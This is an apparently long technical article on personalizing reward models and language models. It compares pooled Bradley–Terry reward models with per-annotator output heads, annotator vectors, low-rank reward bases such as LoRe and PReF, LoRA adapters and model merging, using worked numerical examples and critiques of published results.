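# Personalizing reward models and language models by sharing parameters: user heads, adapters and model merging

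## Why share parameters between people who disagree?

Developers train large language models to give better answers largely by using human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and many such picks are used to train the model. Standard RLHF produces one model for everybody, but people disagree about which answers are good, and hardly anyone supplies enough choices to train a whole model alone. Parameter-sharing methods therefore keep most of the common model and store what is particular to each person or group in a small set of additional parameters, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts.

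### From choices to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

RLHF starts with a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a single score r(x, y). Annotators never supply that score. They only choose, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links their choices to the scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

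Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-scored response is chosen about 73 percent of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88 percent. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the sum of log(1 + e^(−gap)) over all comparisons, where "gap" is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A pooled reward model is fitted this way to everybody's comparisons, regardless of who made them, so a person who contributes more comparisons has more influence on the model.

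The language model that writes the responses, called the policy, then trains against these scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how such training settles disagreements, write its objective as

average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here π is the policy under training and π_base is a fixed reference model, usually the same network before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's distribution over responses has moved from π_base's. Without this penalty, the policy can start producing text that scores well but reads badly, because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers. The ideal solution is π(y | x) proportional to π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)), which weights each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The larger β is, the more closely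 the policy follows the reward rather than the reference. Many other papers put β in front of the penalty, which reverses the meaning of β.

### What pooling does with a contested pair

Suppose 100 people compare a short answer with a long one, and 60 prefer the short one. If g is the short answer's score minus the long answer's, the reward model's loss is 60·ln(1 + e^(−g)) + 40·ln(1 + e^g). The loss is lowest when σ(g) = 0.6, so g = ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A policy that maximizes this reward gives the short answer to all 100 people, including the 40 who preferred the long one.

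The drift penalty helps the 40 users who prefer the long answer, because the policy still writes it sometimes. If the reference model writes both answers equally often, the trained policy writes the short one 60 percent of the time at β = 1 and about 98 percent at β = 10. But these probabilities are the same for every user. At β = 1, an average of 52 people get the answer they prefer (60 percent of the 60 plus 40 percent of the 40), fewer than the 60 who would if the policy always wrote the short answer. A model given the user's identity could satisfy all 100.

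The figure 0.41 also doesn't show where the disagreement comes from. It would be the same if each of the 100 people wavered and picked the short answer six times out of ten. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives the usual justification for the formula, which is that the randomness comes from which annotator is asked, and that each annotator has a personal bias drawn from a logistic distribution. On that reading, the gap describes variation between people rather than any one person's uncertainty. Yet Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard pipeline treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. When two users have exactly opposite preferences, one for a formal reply and one for a casual reply, the pooled scores are roughly equal and fail both users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization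 via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate its method.

With more than two answers, the pooled model applies a voting rule that nobody chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that, with unlimited data and a model free to give each answer any score, this rule is exactly the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose the example also includes a medium-length answer, and the 60 rank short over medium over long, while the 40 rank medium over long over short. The medium answer wins 40 percent of its comparisons with the short one and all of those with the long one, an average of 70 percent. The short answer wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the others. The pooled reward therefore puts the medium answer first, although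 60 of 100 people prefer the short one to it. Many developers replace the individual labels for each pair with the majority's choice before training. The short answer then wins both its comparisons and comes first, but again nobody decided that this was the right way to treat the 40.

A pooled model is enough where everyone agrees, so the value of personalization depends on how often people disagree. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, counted the pairs on which at least one user differed from the others in three datasets. In TL;DR, where five human annotators judged summaries of Reddit posts, this happened on 49 percent of pairs, and on 27 percent at least three users in ten disagreed with the majority. The figures for the other two datasets were 87 and 100 percent, but both are synthetic, and the second was designed to contain opposed preferences.

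### One model for each person

The opposite extreme is to train a separate reward model for each user on that user's comparisons alone. This works well with enough data. Dong and colleagues tested it on datasets of 53,000 to 333,000 samples from five to eight users, and the individual models came second among the methods compared, behind one that also learned from other users.

Reward models usually train on thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary people supply far fewer. In PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked to language models and judged the replies, Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues,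 2026) had a median of 15 test pairs per person from PRISM. For Community Alignment, a larger collection from five countries, the same paper kept only English-language users with at least 50 usable pairs and sampled 200 of them, which raised the median to 225. Adding data also improves accuracy slowly. In *WebGPT* (2021), an early system that answered questions by browsing the web, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percent.

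A few dozen comparisons are far too few to train a large network. A reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer computes the score from that list. In the model that Eldagla and colleagues used, the embedding has 4,096 entries, so training only a private last layer for one user would still mean fitting 4,096 unknowns to perhaps 50 choices. Unless comparisons duplicate one another, some setting of the layer reproduces all 50 choices exactly, and this would be true even if the user had tossed a coin each time. A perfect fit to the training choices therefore gives no information about the next choice, and the prediction depends on what the model assumes beforehand.

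One could instead start each private copy from a good pooled model and adjust it. Dong and colleagues tried this for new simulated users with 30, 100 or 300 pairs each, fine-tuning the pooled model for one pass over the data. This did clearly worse than Group Preference Optimization, which trains a module across many users to predict preferences from a handful of examples. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested one model per user and found that their own method, which shares most of its parameters across users, performed as well with a twenty-fifth of the data. Language models simulating users supplied some or all of the labels in that comparison, so the factor of 25 may not hold for people. Still, there is little doubt that a model gains more from other users' data than from what one person can add in an afternoon.

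Sharing parameters also saves storage. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so private copies for a million users would take up 16 petabytes. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) calls the cost of keeping full copies prohibitive and contrasts them with add-on modules that hold less than 1 percent of the parameters.

### Three places to keep a difference

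A user's preferences can be put in the prompt without changing the network. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends prompts for immediate context and trained parameters for stable, long-term preferences. Its reasons, which it supports more by argument than by measurement, are that a long history has to fit into a limited context window and that prompts guide surface behaviour better than reasoning. Methods that store preferences as parameters differ in which parameters are shared and which are private to each user.

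| Where the difference sits | Shared by all users | Personal | When the personal part gets its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output head of a reward model | The network below the head, often also a small set of scoring functions | A last layer, or a short list of weights | During training for users in the training data; after a few comparisons for newcomers |
| Adapter inside the network | The original weights | A small update to those weights | In a short training run on the user's own data, after the shared model is finished |
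| Proportions of a merger | Several complete policies | One proportion per policy | At deployment |

**Output heads.** The shared part of the network, its backbone, computes the embedding, and each user has a separate last layer that turns it into a score. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the personal part further. Its reward model outputs several scores, a reward basis R(x, y) common to all users, and user u's reward is the weighted sum r_u(x, y) = w_u · R(x, y). The user weights w_u are non-negative and sum to one. Suppose the basis has one function for concision and one for detail, and the short answer scores (1, 0) and the long one (0, 1). A user with weights (0.8, 0.2) then favours the short answer by 0.6, and a user with weights (0.2, 0.8) favours the long one by the same margin. Because the weights can represent this disagreement, the two users' choices no longer pull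 the shared parameters in opposite directions. The basis is trained together with the weights of the users in the training data, then frozen, so adding a new user only requires fitting that user's weights.

Keeping the personal part this small does not by itself prevent memorizing. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted LoRe to their 200 Community Alignment users, it correctly predicted 99.5 percent of the choices it had trained on but only 61 percent of those held back. The reward model they started from predicted 64 percent of the held-back choices. They blame weak regularization, meaning too little pressure to keep the fitted numbers small, but in their better-regularized version the personal terms brought no reliable gain.

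A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, so the layer computes with W + s·B·A, where s is a fixed scale. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the technique, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, reported in *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters did as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks.

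Unlike a head, a private adapter can change how the network processes the prompt, and it can sit in the policy itself, where it changes the generated text directly. It is also much bigger than a list of user weights. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) uses private adapters with 4.19 million parameters per user as its comparison, which comes to about 8.4 terabytes for a million users at two bytes per parameter. The paper's alternative, LINEUP, builds each adapter from components that all users share and fits only eight numbers per user while everything else stays fixed. Adapters can also be shared by all users, as in one variant of LoRe that uses LoRA to tune the shared backbone.

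**Merger proportions.** This design represents a user as a set of weights on several rewards, such as concision, detail and friendliness. The direct approach, scalarized training, trains one policy on the weighted sum of the rewards, so each new set of weights needs a new run. Three rewards weighted in steps of a tenth allow 66 combinations, and five allow 1,001. Bose and colleagues face the same problem after learning a user's weights, because training a separate policy for every possible weight vector is impractical.

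Model merging avoids the extra runs. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes training one policy per reward and then averaging the policies' parameters: θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Kθ_K, where θ_k is all the parameters of policy k and the merge coefficients λ sum to one. The user's preferences affect only the λs, so three training runs cover all 66 combinations and everything between them. It is far from obvious that averaging two networks' parameters should produce a working network, let alone a sensible compromise.

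The standard for judging such compromises is Pareto-optimality. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on another. Suppose three policies score (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) on concision and detail. The third is not Pareto-optimal, because the second beats it on both rewards. The first two are Pareto-optimal, and the choice between them depends on how much each reward should count. Scalarized training with positive weights produces a Pareto-optimal policy if it finds the maximum, because any policy that was better on one reward and no worse on the rest would have a higher weighted sum. A merged policy is not guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal.

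Designers can also combine these storage places. *MTA* (2025) keeps a bank of adapters trained for selected "anchor" users. For a new user, it finds the two anchors with the most similar written histories, averages their adapters weighted by similarity, and adapts the result to the new user.

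## How does one encoder with a separate head for each annotator or group work?

Separate output heads come from text classification, where annotators often disagree about whether a post is hateful or a reply ironic. Researchers usually trained on the majority label. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept every annotator's labels and gave each annotator a separate classifier layer on a shared encoder (that field's name for the backbone). Their paper and the 2023 studies discussed below used BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than the language models inside current reward models. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to present systems, but the reasons the design worked or failed still apply.

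### A layer for each annotator

The encoder turns a text x into an embedding h of 768 numbers. Annotator j's head is one fully connected layer, W_j·h + b_j, and a softmax converts its outputs into probabilities for "hateful" and "not hateful". Training minimizes

Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ A_i} −log p_j(y_ij | x_i),

where y_ij is annotator j's label for text i, and A_i contains only the annotators who labelled that text. Missing labels therefore add nothing to the loss.

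The main test used the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators labeled it, but each post has only about three labels, so a typical post updates the encoder and three of the 18 heads. At prediction time, all 18 heads output a label, including those whose annotators never saw the post, and the majority label becomes the prediction. Using the same heads for every post removes an inconsistency in the raw data, where two posts with the same slur can get opposite majority labels just because different people read them.

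Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared this "multi-task" model with two other ways of modeling each annotator separately. The ensemble trains a complete BERT for each annotator. The multi-label model has a single layer with 18 outputs, one per annotator, each passed through a sigmoid. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags), on a scale of 0 to 100.

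| Model | F1 on the majority's label | F1 on individual labels | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not reported | 20.5 |
| Ensemble, one BERT per annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task, separate heads | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The ensemble was the worst at predicting the majority label, probably because each of its models was trained only on the posts that one annotator labeled. Separate heads on a shared encoder avoid this and take almost no extra time. They also beat the multi-label model by about 2.5 points, which is harder to explain. A softmax over two outputs equals a sigmoid of their difference, so the two designs, as the paper describes them, can represent exactly the same predictions. The gap presumably comes from differences in how the two models are trained.

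The ordinary classifier's missing score on individual labels matters more for personalization. Without that score, the experiment can't show that a person's own head predicts that person's labels better than a shared model does.

On GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that 82 annotators labelled for emotions, the separate heads scored higher than the classifier trained on majority labels for joy and sadness, but lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Twenty-nine annotators had supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels each, and because every emotion is rare, some heads had no positive examples. With only the other 53 annotators, the heads scored higher on four of the six emotions, but by less than a point each. The standard deviations between runs were two to six points.

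### What the spread between heads measures

If a share p of the heads outputs "hateful", the variance of their outputs is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that this variance tracked the annotators' real disagreement better than two common measures of a single classifier's uncertainty, its output probability and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout repeatedly switches off random parts of the network and records how much the prediction changes. The variance was also useful for flagging likely errors, since it averaged 0.170 when the heads' majority was wrong and 0.049 when it was right.

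However, the variance across heads reflects the model's uncertainty as well as human disagreement. All the annotators who read a post declaring it OK to be a Nazi called it hateful, but only 44 percent of the heads did, which puts the variance close to its maximum. Separate heads also aren't necessary for estimating disagreement. The same researchers trained a single network to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and it did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47.

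Separate heads performed poorly in a more recent experiment. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when four annotators would disagree about the human values behind an argument, such as achievement or personal security. When they inferred disagreement from each annotator's predicted labels, separate heads reached an F1 of 0.25 (on a scale of 0 to 1), one model that took the annotator's ID as input with the text reached 0.32, and a complete model per annotator reached 0.36. All three scored below random guessing, at 0.51. Models trained to predict disagreement directly scored 0.70 with BERT and 0.80 with Llama 3.1, a larger language model.

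The heads did worse than guessing, which makes the comparison suspect. A guesser's precision equals the share of contested cases in the test data, which was 0.53, while the heads' precision was 0.31. Taken at face value, this means the heads disagreed mostly where people agreed. It seems more likely that the guesser and the direct models were tested on more evenly balanced data, since Homayounirad and colleagues added paraphrases of the rarer class for the direct models only. The ranking of the three methods that predict individual labels is more reliable evidence, and the heads came last in it, though on only one dataset.

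### From labels to rewards

To make a reward model, each head outputs one score instead of label probabilities: r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the backbone's embedding of the prompt and response, and w_u is user u's head. The Bradley–Terry loss for one of user u's comparisons becomes

log(1 + e^(−w_u · (φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)))),

with y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. The comparison updates w_u and the backbone, and no other user's head. For a personal answer there is no vote, because the system scores the candidate responses with that user's head alone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the same layout for another purpose. It removes the word-predicting layer from an instruction-tuned language model and attaches two linear heads, which output a response's average reward and its variance rather than two people's scores.

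Heads trained on comparisons also can't learn how strict an annotator is, which heads trained on labels can. Suppose two annotators would rank all posts identically from least to most hateful, but one of them flags anything mildly rude. A classifier needs a different head for each, though the heads may differ only in the offset b_j. In a reward model they can share one head, because an offset raises both responses' scores equally and cancels in the difference. Strict and lenient annotators are common in hate-speech data, so some of the improvement from separate heads there may not carry over to reward models. The head must still learn which features of a response a user values, and that takes more data than learning a threshold.

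### Heads for groups

When data is scarce, a group of annotators can share a head. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested clustering annotators by how often they agree, and Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Majority Voting* on sentiment, emotion and hate-speech datasets, most of them in African languages. They computed the agreement between each pair of annotators on the texts both had labelled, grouped the annotators with a standard clustering algorithm, and took one label per cluster for each text. Heads for clusters beat heads for individuals on 11 of the 15 datasets where they compared the two.

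The largest gain came on Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, where one of 11 annotators had supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. F1 averaged over the three classes rose from 25.1 with individual heads to 62.5 with cluster heads. But 55 percent of those posts are negative, so a model that labeled every post negative would score about 24. The individual heads had apparently learned almost nothing, so the result shows that cluster heads avoided failed training more than it shows that they represented anyone's perspective better. Belay and colleagues also scored all models against the overall majority label, so they didn't measure what a cluster's members lose by sharing a head.

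A head shared by a group is a pooled model of that group, so when the members split 60 to 40, the minority still gets the majority's ranking. The choice of groups therefore matters a great deal. Grouping annotators by how much they agree puts like-minded people together, whereas people of the same ethnicity or age may have little in common in their judgements.

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) uses demographic groups to predict whether a post is toxic, which is reasonable because the people a post targets may judge it differently. With four annotator groups and four target groups, a head for every combination would require 16 heads, and some combinations make up only about 1 percent of the data. The paper instead gives each annotator group and each target group its own head, eight in total, and adds the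 outputs of the two that apply. Every label by a Black annotator then trains the same annotator head, whichever group the post targets.

They also tested the effect of merging the labels within each group. Training on one merged label per group gave an F1 of 0.64 averaged over groups and 0.61 over all predictions, while training on each member's label gave 0.65 and 0.64. With all the labels, a head can learn that a group is split 70 to 30 and reflect this in its probability, but it still can't predict which members are in the 30%.

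### Annotators with few labels, and annotators with none

Separate heads use data inefficiently when users have similar tastes, because one user's comparisons can help another only through the shared backbone. If the backbone is fixed and a user's head starts at zero, training moves the head only along the differences between embeddings in that user's own comparisons. If two users have the same taste and 50 comparisons each, each head learns from only 50 comparisons, while a common head could have learned from all 100.

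Sharing the backbone can also hurt performance. In *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023) entered a model with separate heads in a competition on learning from disagreement, and it did worse than an ordinary BERT classifier on all four datasets. Sparse labels could explain the result on one dataset, which had over 800 annotators, but not on a set of Arabic tweets, where a conservative man, a liberal woman and a moderate woman each labelled every tweet. There the model's F1 was 0.58, compared with 0.78 for the BERT classifier. Vitsakis and colleagues suspect the small training set of 657 tweets and losses that pull the encoder in conflicting directions.

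An alternative is to represent each annotator as a vector and share one classifier among all of them. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called AART, which adds annotator a's vector f(a) to the text's embedding e(x) and classifies the sum. Training penalizes long vectors, which keeps an annotator with few labels close to the common prediction. A contrastive term in the loss also pulls two annotators' vectors together when they gave a text the same label and pushes them apart when they didn't. An annotator with ten labels can therefore end up near prolific annotators who label texts similarly.

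Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, based their model on recommender systems, which use many people's ratings to predict how one person will rate an item. It encodes the text and the annotator's ID separately, and another network combines the two vectors to predict a label. They tested it on judgements of whether arguments are concrete and whether conclusions are valid or novel. Both papers compute F1 for each annotator and then average the scores, so an annotator with ten labels counts as much as one with a thousand.

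| Study | Task | Annotators | Trained on majority labels | Separate heads | Annotator vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokhberian and colleagues | Offensive tweets | 819 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| | Irony | 74 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| | Toxic tweets | 334 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Heinisch and colleagues | Concreteness | 5 | 53.8 | 50.8 | 57.8 |
| | Validity | 5 | 47.6 | 53.8 | 66.0 |
| | Novelty | 5 | 43.5 | 47.0 | 62.0 |

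Separate heads are useful for annotators who label a lot. On four of the six tasks, they predicted individuals worse than a classifier that ignores who the annotators are. But when every label counts equally, so that prolific annotators dominate the score, the heads beat the majority-trained classifier on all three tasks that Mokhberian and colleagues used. On irony, where each annotator had supplied about 200 labels, they also slightly outscored AART, 66.8 to 66.2.

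The last column is weaker evidence for personalization than it looks. Heinisch and colleagues report that their best recommender predicted almost the same label for all five annotators of a text. It predicted "intermediate" concreteness five times for a two-word German complaint about a cycle path blocked by parked cars, although the annotators' ratings ranged from low to high. Since the model rarely distinguishes between people, personalization can't explain much of its lead. It may be a better shared model because it was trained on each person's labels rather than on one merged label per text. The main comparisons in both papers lack the obvious control, a single classifier trained on all the individual labels without annotator information. A variant of the recommender with a separate text encoder for each annotator predicted different labels for different annotators more often, and got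 four of the five cycle-path ratings right, but it scored lower on validity and novelty and needs a whole language model per person.

AART adds an annotator vector f(a) to the text embedding e(x) and passes the sum to a shared classifier. If that classifier is one linear layer W, as the description suggests, then W(e(x) + f(a)) = W·e(x) + W·f(a), and the annotator's term is the same for every text. The vector can then only make an annotator stricter or more lenient. In a reward model, that term would cancel whenever two responses are compared, so all users would get the same ranking. A personalized reward needs the user's vector to interact with the response, for example by multiplying its features, as a separate head does.

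Later work in text classification mostly used annotator vectors. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, reports that these vectors scale to thousands of annotators who each supply few labels. It also describes newer systems in which a second network generates a low-rank adapter for each annotator. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) compares one such system with AART.

A new user has no head or vector. Heinisch and colleagues suggest asking new users to label a few examples, but they didn't test this, because every annotator in their test data had also appeared in training. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025), which predicts how listeners judge the emotion in recorded speech, trains 1,998 annotator heads and reuses them for people from other datasets. If a new user has labeled some examples, the model can use the heads of existing annotators. Otherwise, it averages all 1,998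 outputs, so every new user gets the same prediction for a given recording. One can also train a new head on a frozen backbone, but a few dozen comparisons are too few to fit a full head, so later reward models mix each user's head from a small shared basis.

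## How can a new user's reward be learned from a few comparisons?

Low-rank reward models build each user's reward head as a weighted sum of a small set of shared basis functions, so a new user's few comparisons only have to determine the weights.

### From a table of ratings to a reward basis

The design comes from recommender systems. A table P holds the reward that each item gives each user, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each user has compared only a few items, so most of the table is unknown. Matrix factorization fills the gaps by assuming that P = WR, where W holds B weights for each user, R holds B scores for each item, and B is much smaller than the number of users or items. Each user's row of P is then a weighted sum of the same B rows of R. For 1,000 users, 10,000 items and B = 5, the table has 10 million entries, but W and R together have only 55,000.

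For a language model, an item is a prompt together with a response. Almost every response is new, so a table with a column for each one would be useless. In LoRe, Bose and colleagues compute the B scores from the text instead. Their experiments use R(x, y) = A·e(x, y), where e(x, y) is the backbone's embedding and A is a trainable matrix with B rows. User u's reward is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · R(x, y) = (w_u A) · e(x, y).

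The product w_u A is an ordinary user head with 4,096 entries, except that it must be a mixture of the B rows of A. A matrix of all the users' heads therefore has rank at most B, which is why the design is called low-rank. Separate heads for the 643 PRISM participants in LoRe's training data would take 2.6 million numbers. With five basis functions, LoRe needs 20,480 numbers for the basis and 3,215 for the participants' weights.

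### Fitting the basis, then the newcomer

In the first training stage, LoRe chooses the basis and the weights of all seen users (those in the training data) to minimize

Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ log(1 + e^(−w_u · (R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)))),

where the inner sum runs over user u's n_u comparisons. Dividing by n_u gives every user the same say in the basis, however many comparisons they supplied. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, adds up all comparisons without this division, as a pooled reward model does.

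The second stage freezes the basis and fits only the new user's weights. This is logistic regression with B inputs, each of which is the difference between the chosen and rejected responses on one basis function. The problem is convex, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The first stage isn't convex, because it learns both the weights and the basis, which are multiplied together.

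### Three versions from 2025

Three groups published versions of this design in 2025: LoRe, PReF and the reward-feature model, which Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues proposed in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*.

| Method | User weights | Network that computes the basis | How a new user's weights are found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Non-negative, summing to one | A linear map on the frozen embeddings of an existing reward model | Lowest loss on the comparisons the user happens to supply |
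| PReF | Any real numbers | A language model with 0.5 billion parameters and a linear output layer | Lowest loss plus a penalty on large weights, after questions chosen for that user |
| Reward-feature model | Any real numbers | A fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters and one output per function | Logistic regression on the user's comparisons |

Lee and colleagues write PReF's weights as non-negative and summing to one, but that is true only of LoRe.

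PReF has the most elaborate first stage. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the training data in a table of users by response pairs, with a 1 where the user chose the first response and a 0 where the user chose the second. They use a singular value decomposition to approximate this table as the product of two thin matrices, which provide starting values for the user weights and each pair's basis scores. The researchers first train the network to reproduce those scores from the text, then refine the network and the weights together using the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

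The penalty on large user weights applies here too, because the data alone can't determine the scale of the weights. Doubling every basis function and halving every weight leaves all rewards unchanged. Results varied more between training runs without the decomposition or without the penalty.

The decomposition needs different users to have judged the same response pairs. The participants in PRISM each had their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model simulate the judgments of 50 participants for each pair. This filled only about 3 percent of the table of users' judgments.

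Barreto and colleagues also simulated their main test users, but without a language model. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each user either liked (+1) or disliked (−1) each feature, which allows 8,192 different users. The reward-feature model had to learn its own features from the users' choices, without access to these 13.

Barreto and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which trains a pooled reward model without user identities and then refits only its last layer to each new user. With ten comparisons per user, this did no better than the unmodified pooled model. They conclude that features learned without telling users apart can't capture how users differ. There is good reason to expect this, because if half the raters like long answers and half dislike them, their effects on the pooled loss cancel, and measuring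 length does not reduce it. But the refitted layer also had far more weights to learn from ten comparisons than the reward-feature model's 32, which could explain the failure on its own. LoRe builds its basis on the embeddings of a reward model trained without user identities, so it depends on those embeddings retaining some information about how users differ.

A larger basis can represent more tastes, but it requires estimating more weights for each new user. With 40 comparisons per new user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six functions. Reward-feature models handled strong disagreement only with 32 or more functions, even though the preferences were generated from 13 features. Both results come from simulated users. LoRe sets the number of functions, between 2 and 50, by accuracy on validation data.

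### Opposite tastes and the sign of the weights

Suppose the basis has a single function φ that measures length, and the first response in a pair exceeds the second by c > 0 on it. User A likes long answers and user B likes short ones. Their reward gaps for this pair are w_A·c and w_B·c, and to represent their tastes the model needs

w_A·c > 0 > w_B·c.

Since c is positive, w_B must be negative. Non-negative weights can change how much length counts but can't make it count against a response, so the best non-negative weight for user B is zero, which means indifference. If the weights must also sum to one, both users get a weight of 1 and the same reward. With signed weights, w_A = 1 and w_B = −1 solve the problem.

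LoRe can still represent these two users if its basis contains a second function equal to −φ. The gap is then (w₁ − w₂)·c, which runs from c at weights (1, 0) to −c at (0, 1). In general, B + 1 functions with non-negative weights can cover every direction of taste that B functions with signed weights can, so LoRe doesn't need twice as many. For example, three arrows in a plane, set 120 degrees apart, can be mixed with non-negative weights to point in any direction. But LoRe can't represent every strength of preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a user who picks the shorter answer 95 percent of the time has a longer weight vector than one who picks it 60 percent of the time, and LoRe can't scale up its weights because they must sum to one.

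LoRe's restriction also has an advantage. Suppose every basis function contains the same component q, such as general writing quality, so that R_k = q + s_k. Because the weights sum to one, w · R = q + w · s, and every user's reward includes q at full strength. If all the functions score a coherent answer above gibberish, no set of weights LoRe allows can reverse that ranking, whereas signed weights could. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made functions for agreed qualities such as safety and factuality, but in their model a few odd choices from a new user could give factuality a negative weight.

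The preferences that Shenfeld and colleagues simulated came in opposites, such as verbose and concise. Signed weights suit these preferences because a user's weight on a single function can place them anywhere between the two opposites. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the main directions in PReF's learned basis, it returned labels like "Informal vs. Formal".

### What two comparisons can determine

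Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two basis functions, and a new user has made two comparisons. The chosen response's values on the two functions minus the rejected response's values are (1, −0.5) in the first comparison and (0.5, 1) in the second. The likelihood of weights (w₁, w₂) is the probability they assign to both choices, σ(w₁ − 0.5w₂) × σ(0.5w₁ + w₂).

| Weights | Gap in the first comparison | Gap in the second comparison | Likelihood |
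|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 1 | 0.28 |

The likelihood rises all the way from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so LoRe's rule puts this user at the corner (1, 0), which removes the second function from the reward. The two choices are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, since they are only about 1.2 times as likely under (1, 0) as under equal weights. Averaging over all permitted weights in proportion to their likelihood gives (0.54, 0.46), which is close to equal weights.

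The two estimates can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose the responses in a new pair differ by (0.2, −2), so the first is slightly better on the first function and much worse on the second. The corner estimate gives a gap of 0.2, which favors the first response, while the averaged weights give a gap of −0.81, which favors the second response.

With signed weights, the same data create a different problem because the likelihood has no maximum. The weights (3, 1) give both comparisons a gap of 2.5, (6, 2) give them a gap of 5, and scaling the weights up further keeps raising the likelihood toward 1. PReF prevents this by adding a penalty of (β/2)·‖w‖² to the loss. With β = 1, the estimate is about (0.57, 0.19), and a smaller β gives larger weights in the same proportion. With so little data, the strength of the reward depends as much on β as on the user. Before the user has answered anything,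 the penalty sets all weights to zero, which describes someone indifferent between any two answers rather than a typical person.

More comparisons improve the estimate slowly. If further comparisons resembled these two and the user really weighted both functions equally, the standard error of the first weight would be around 0.4 after 20 comparisons, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 330. Users who choose more consistently have larger reward gaps and need fewer comparisons.

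This partly explains why so few comparisons suffice in simulations. One of LoRe's tests gave each new simulated user nine comparisons. Each paired the response the user scored highest with the one they scored lowest, and the user always chose the higher-scored one. The simulated users of Barreto and colleagues also never made mistakes, and 30 comparisons were enough. Real people choose less consistently, and often between two answers of similar quality.

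### Choosing which questions to ask

If a user will answer only 15 questions, it makes sense to pick informative ones. PReF records what it has learned about the user in a matrix

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p)·d·dᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, d is the difference between the two responses' basis scores in a past comparison and p is the predicted probability of choosing the first one. A question whose answer was predictable has p near 0 or 1 and adds almost nothing. For a possible next question with difference d, the quantity dᵀH⁻¹d measures how uncertain the model still is about the gap. PReF asks the question for which this is largest.

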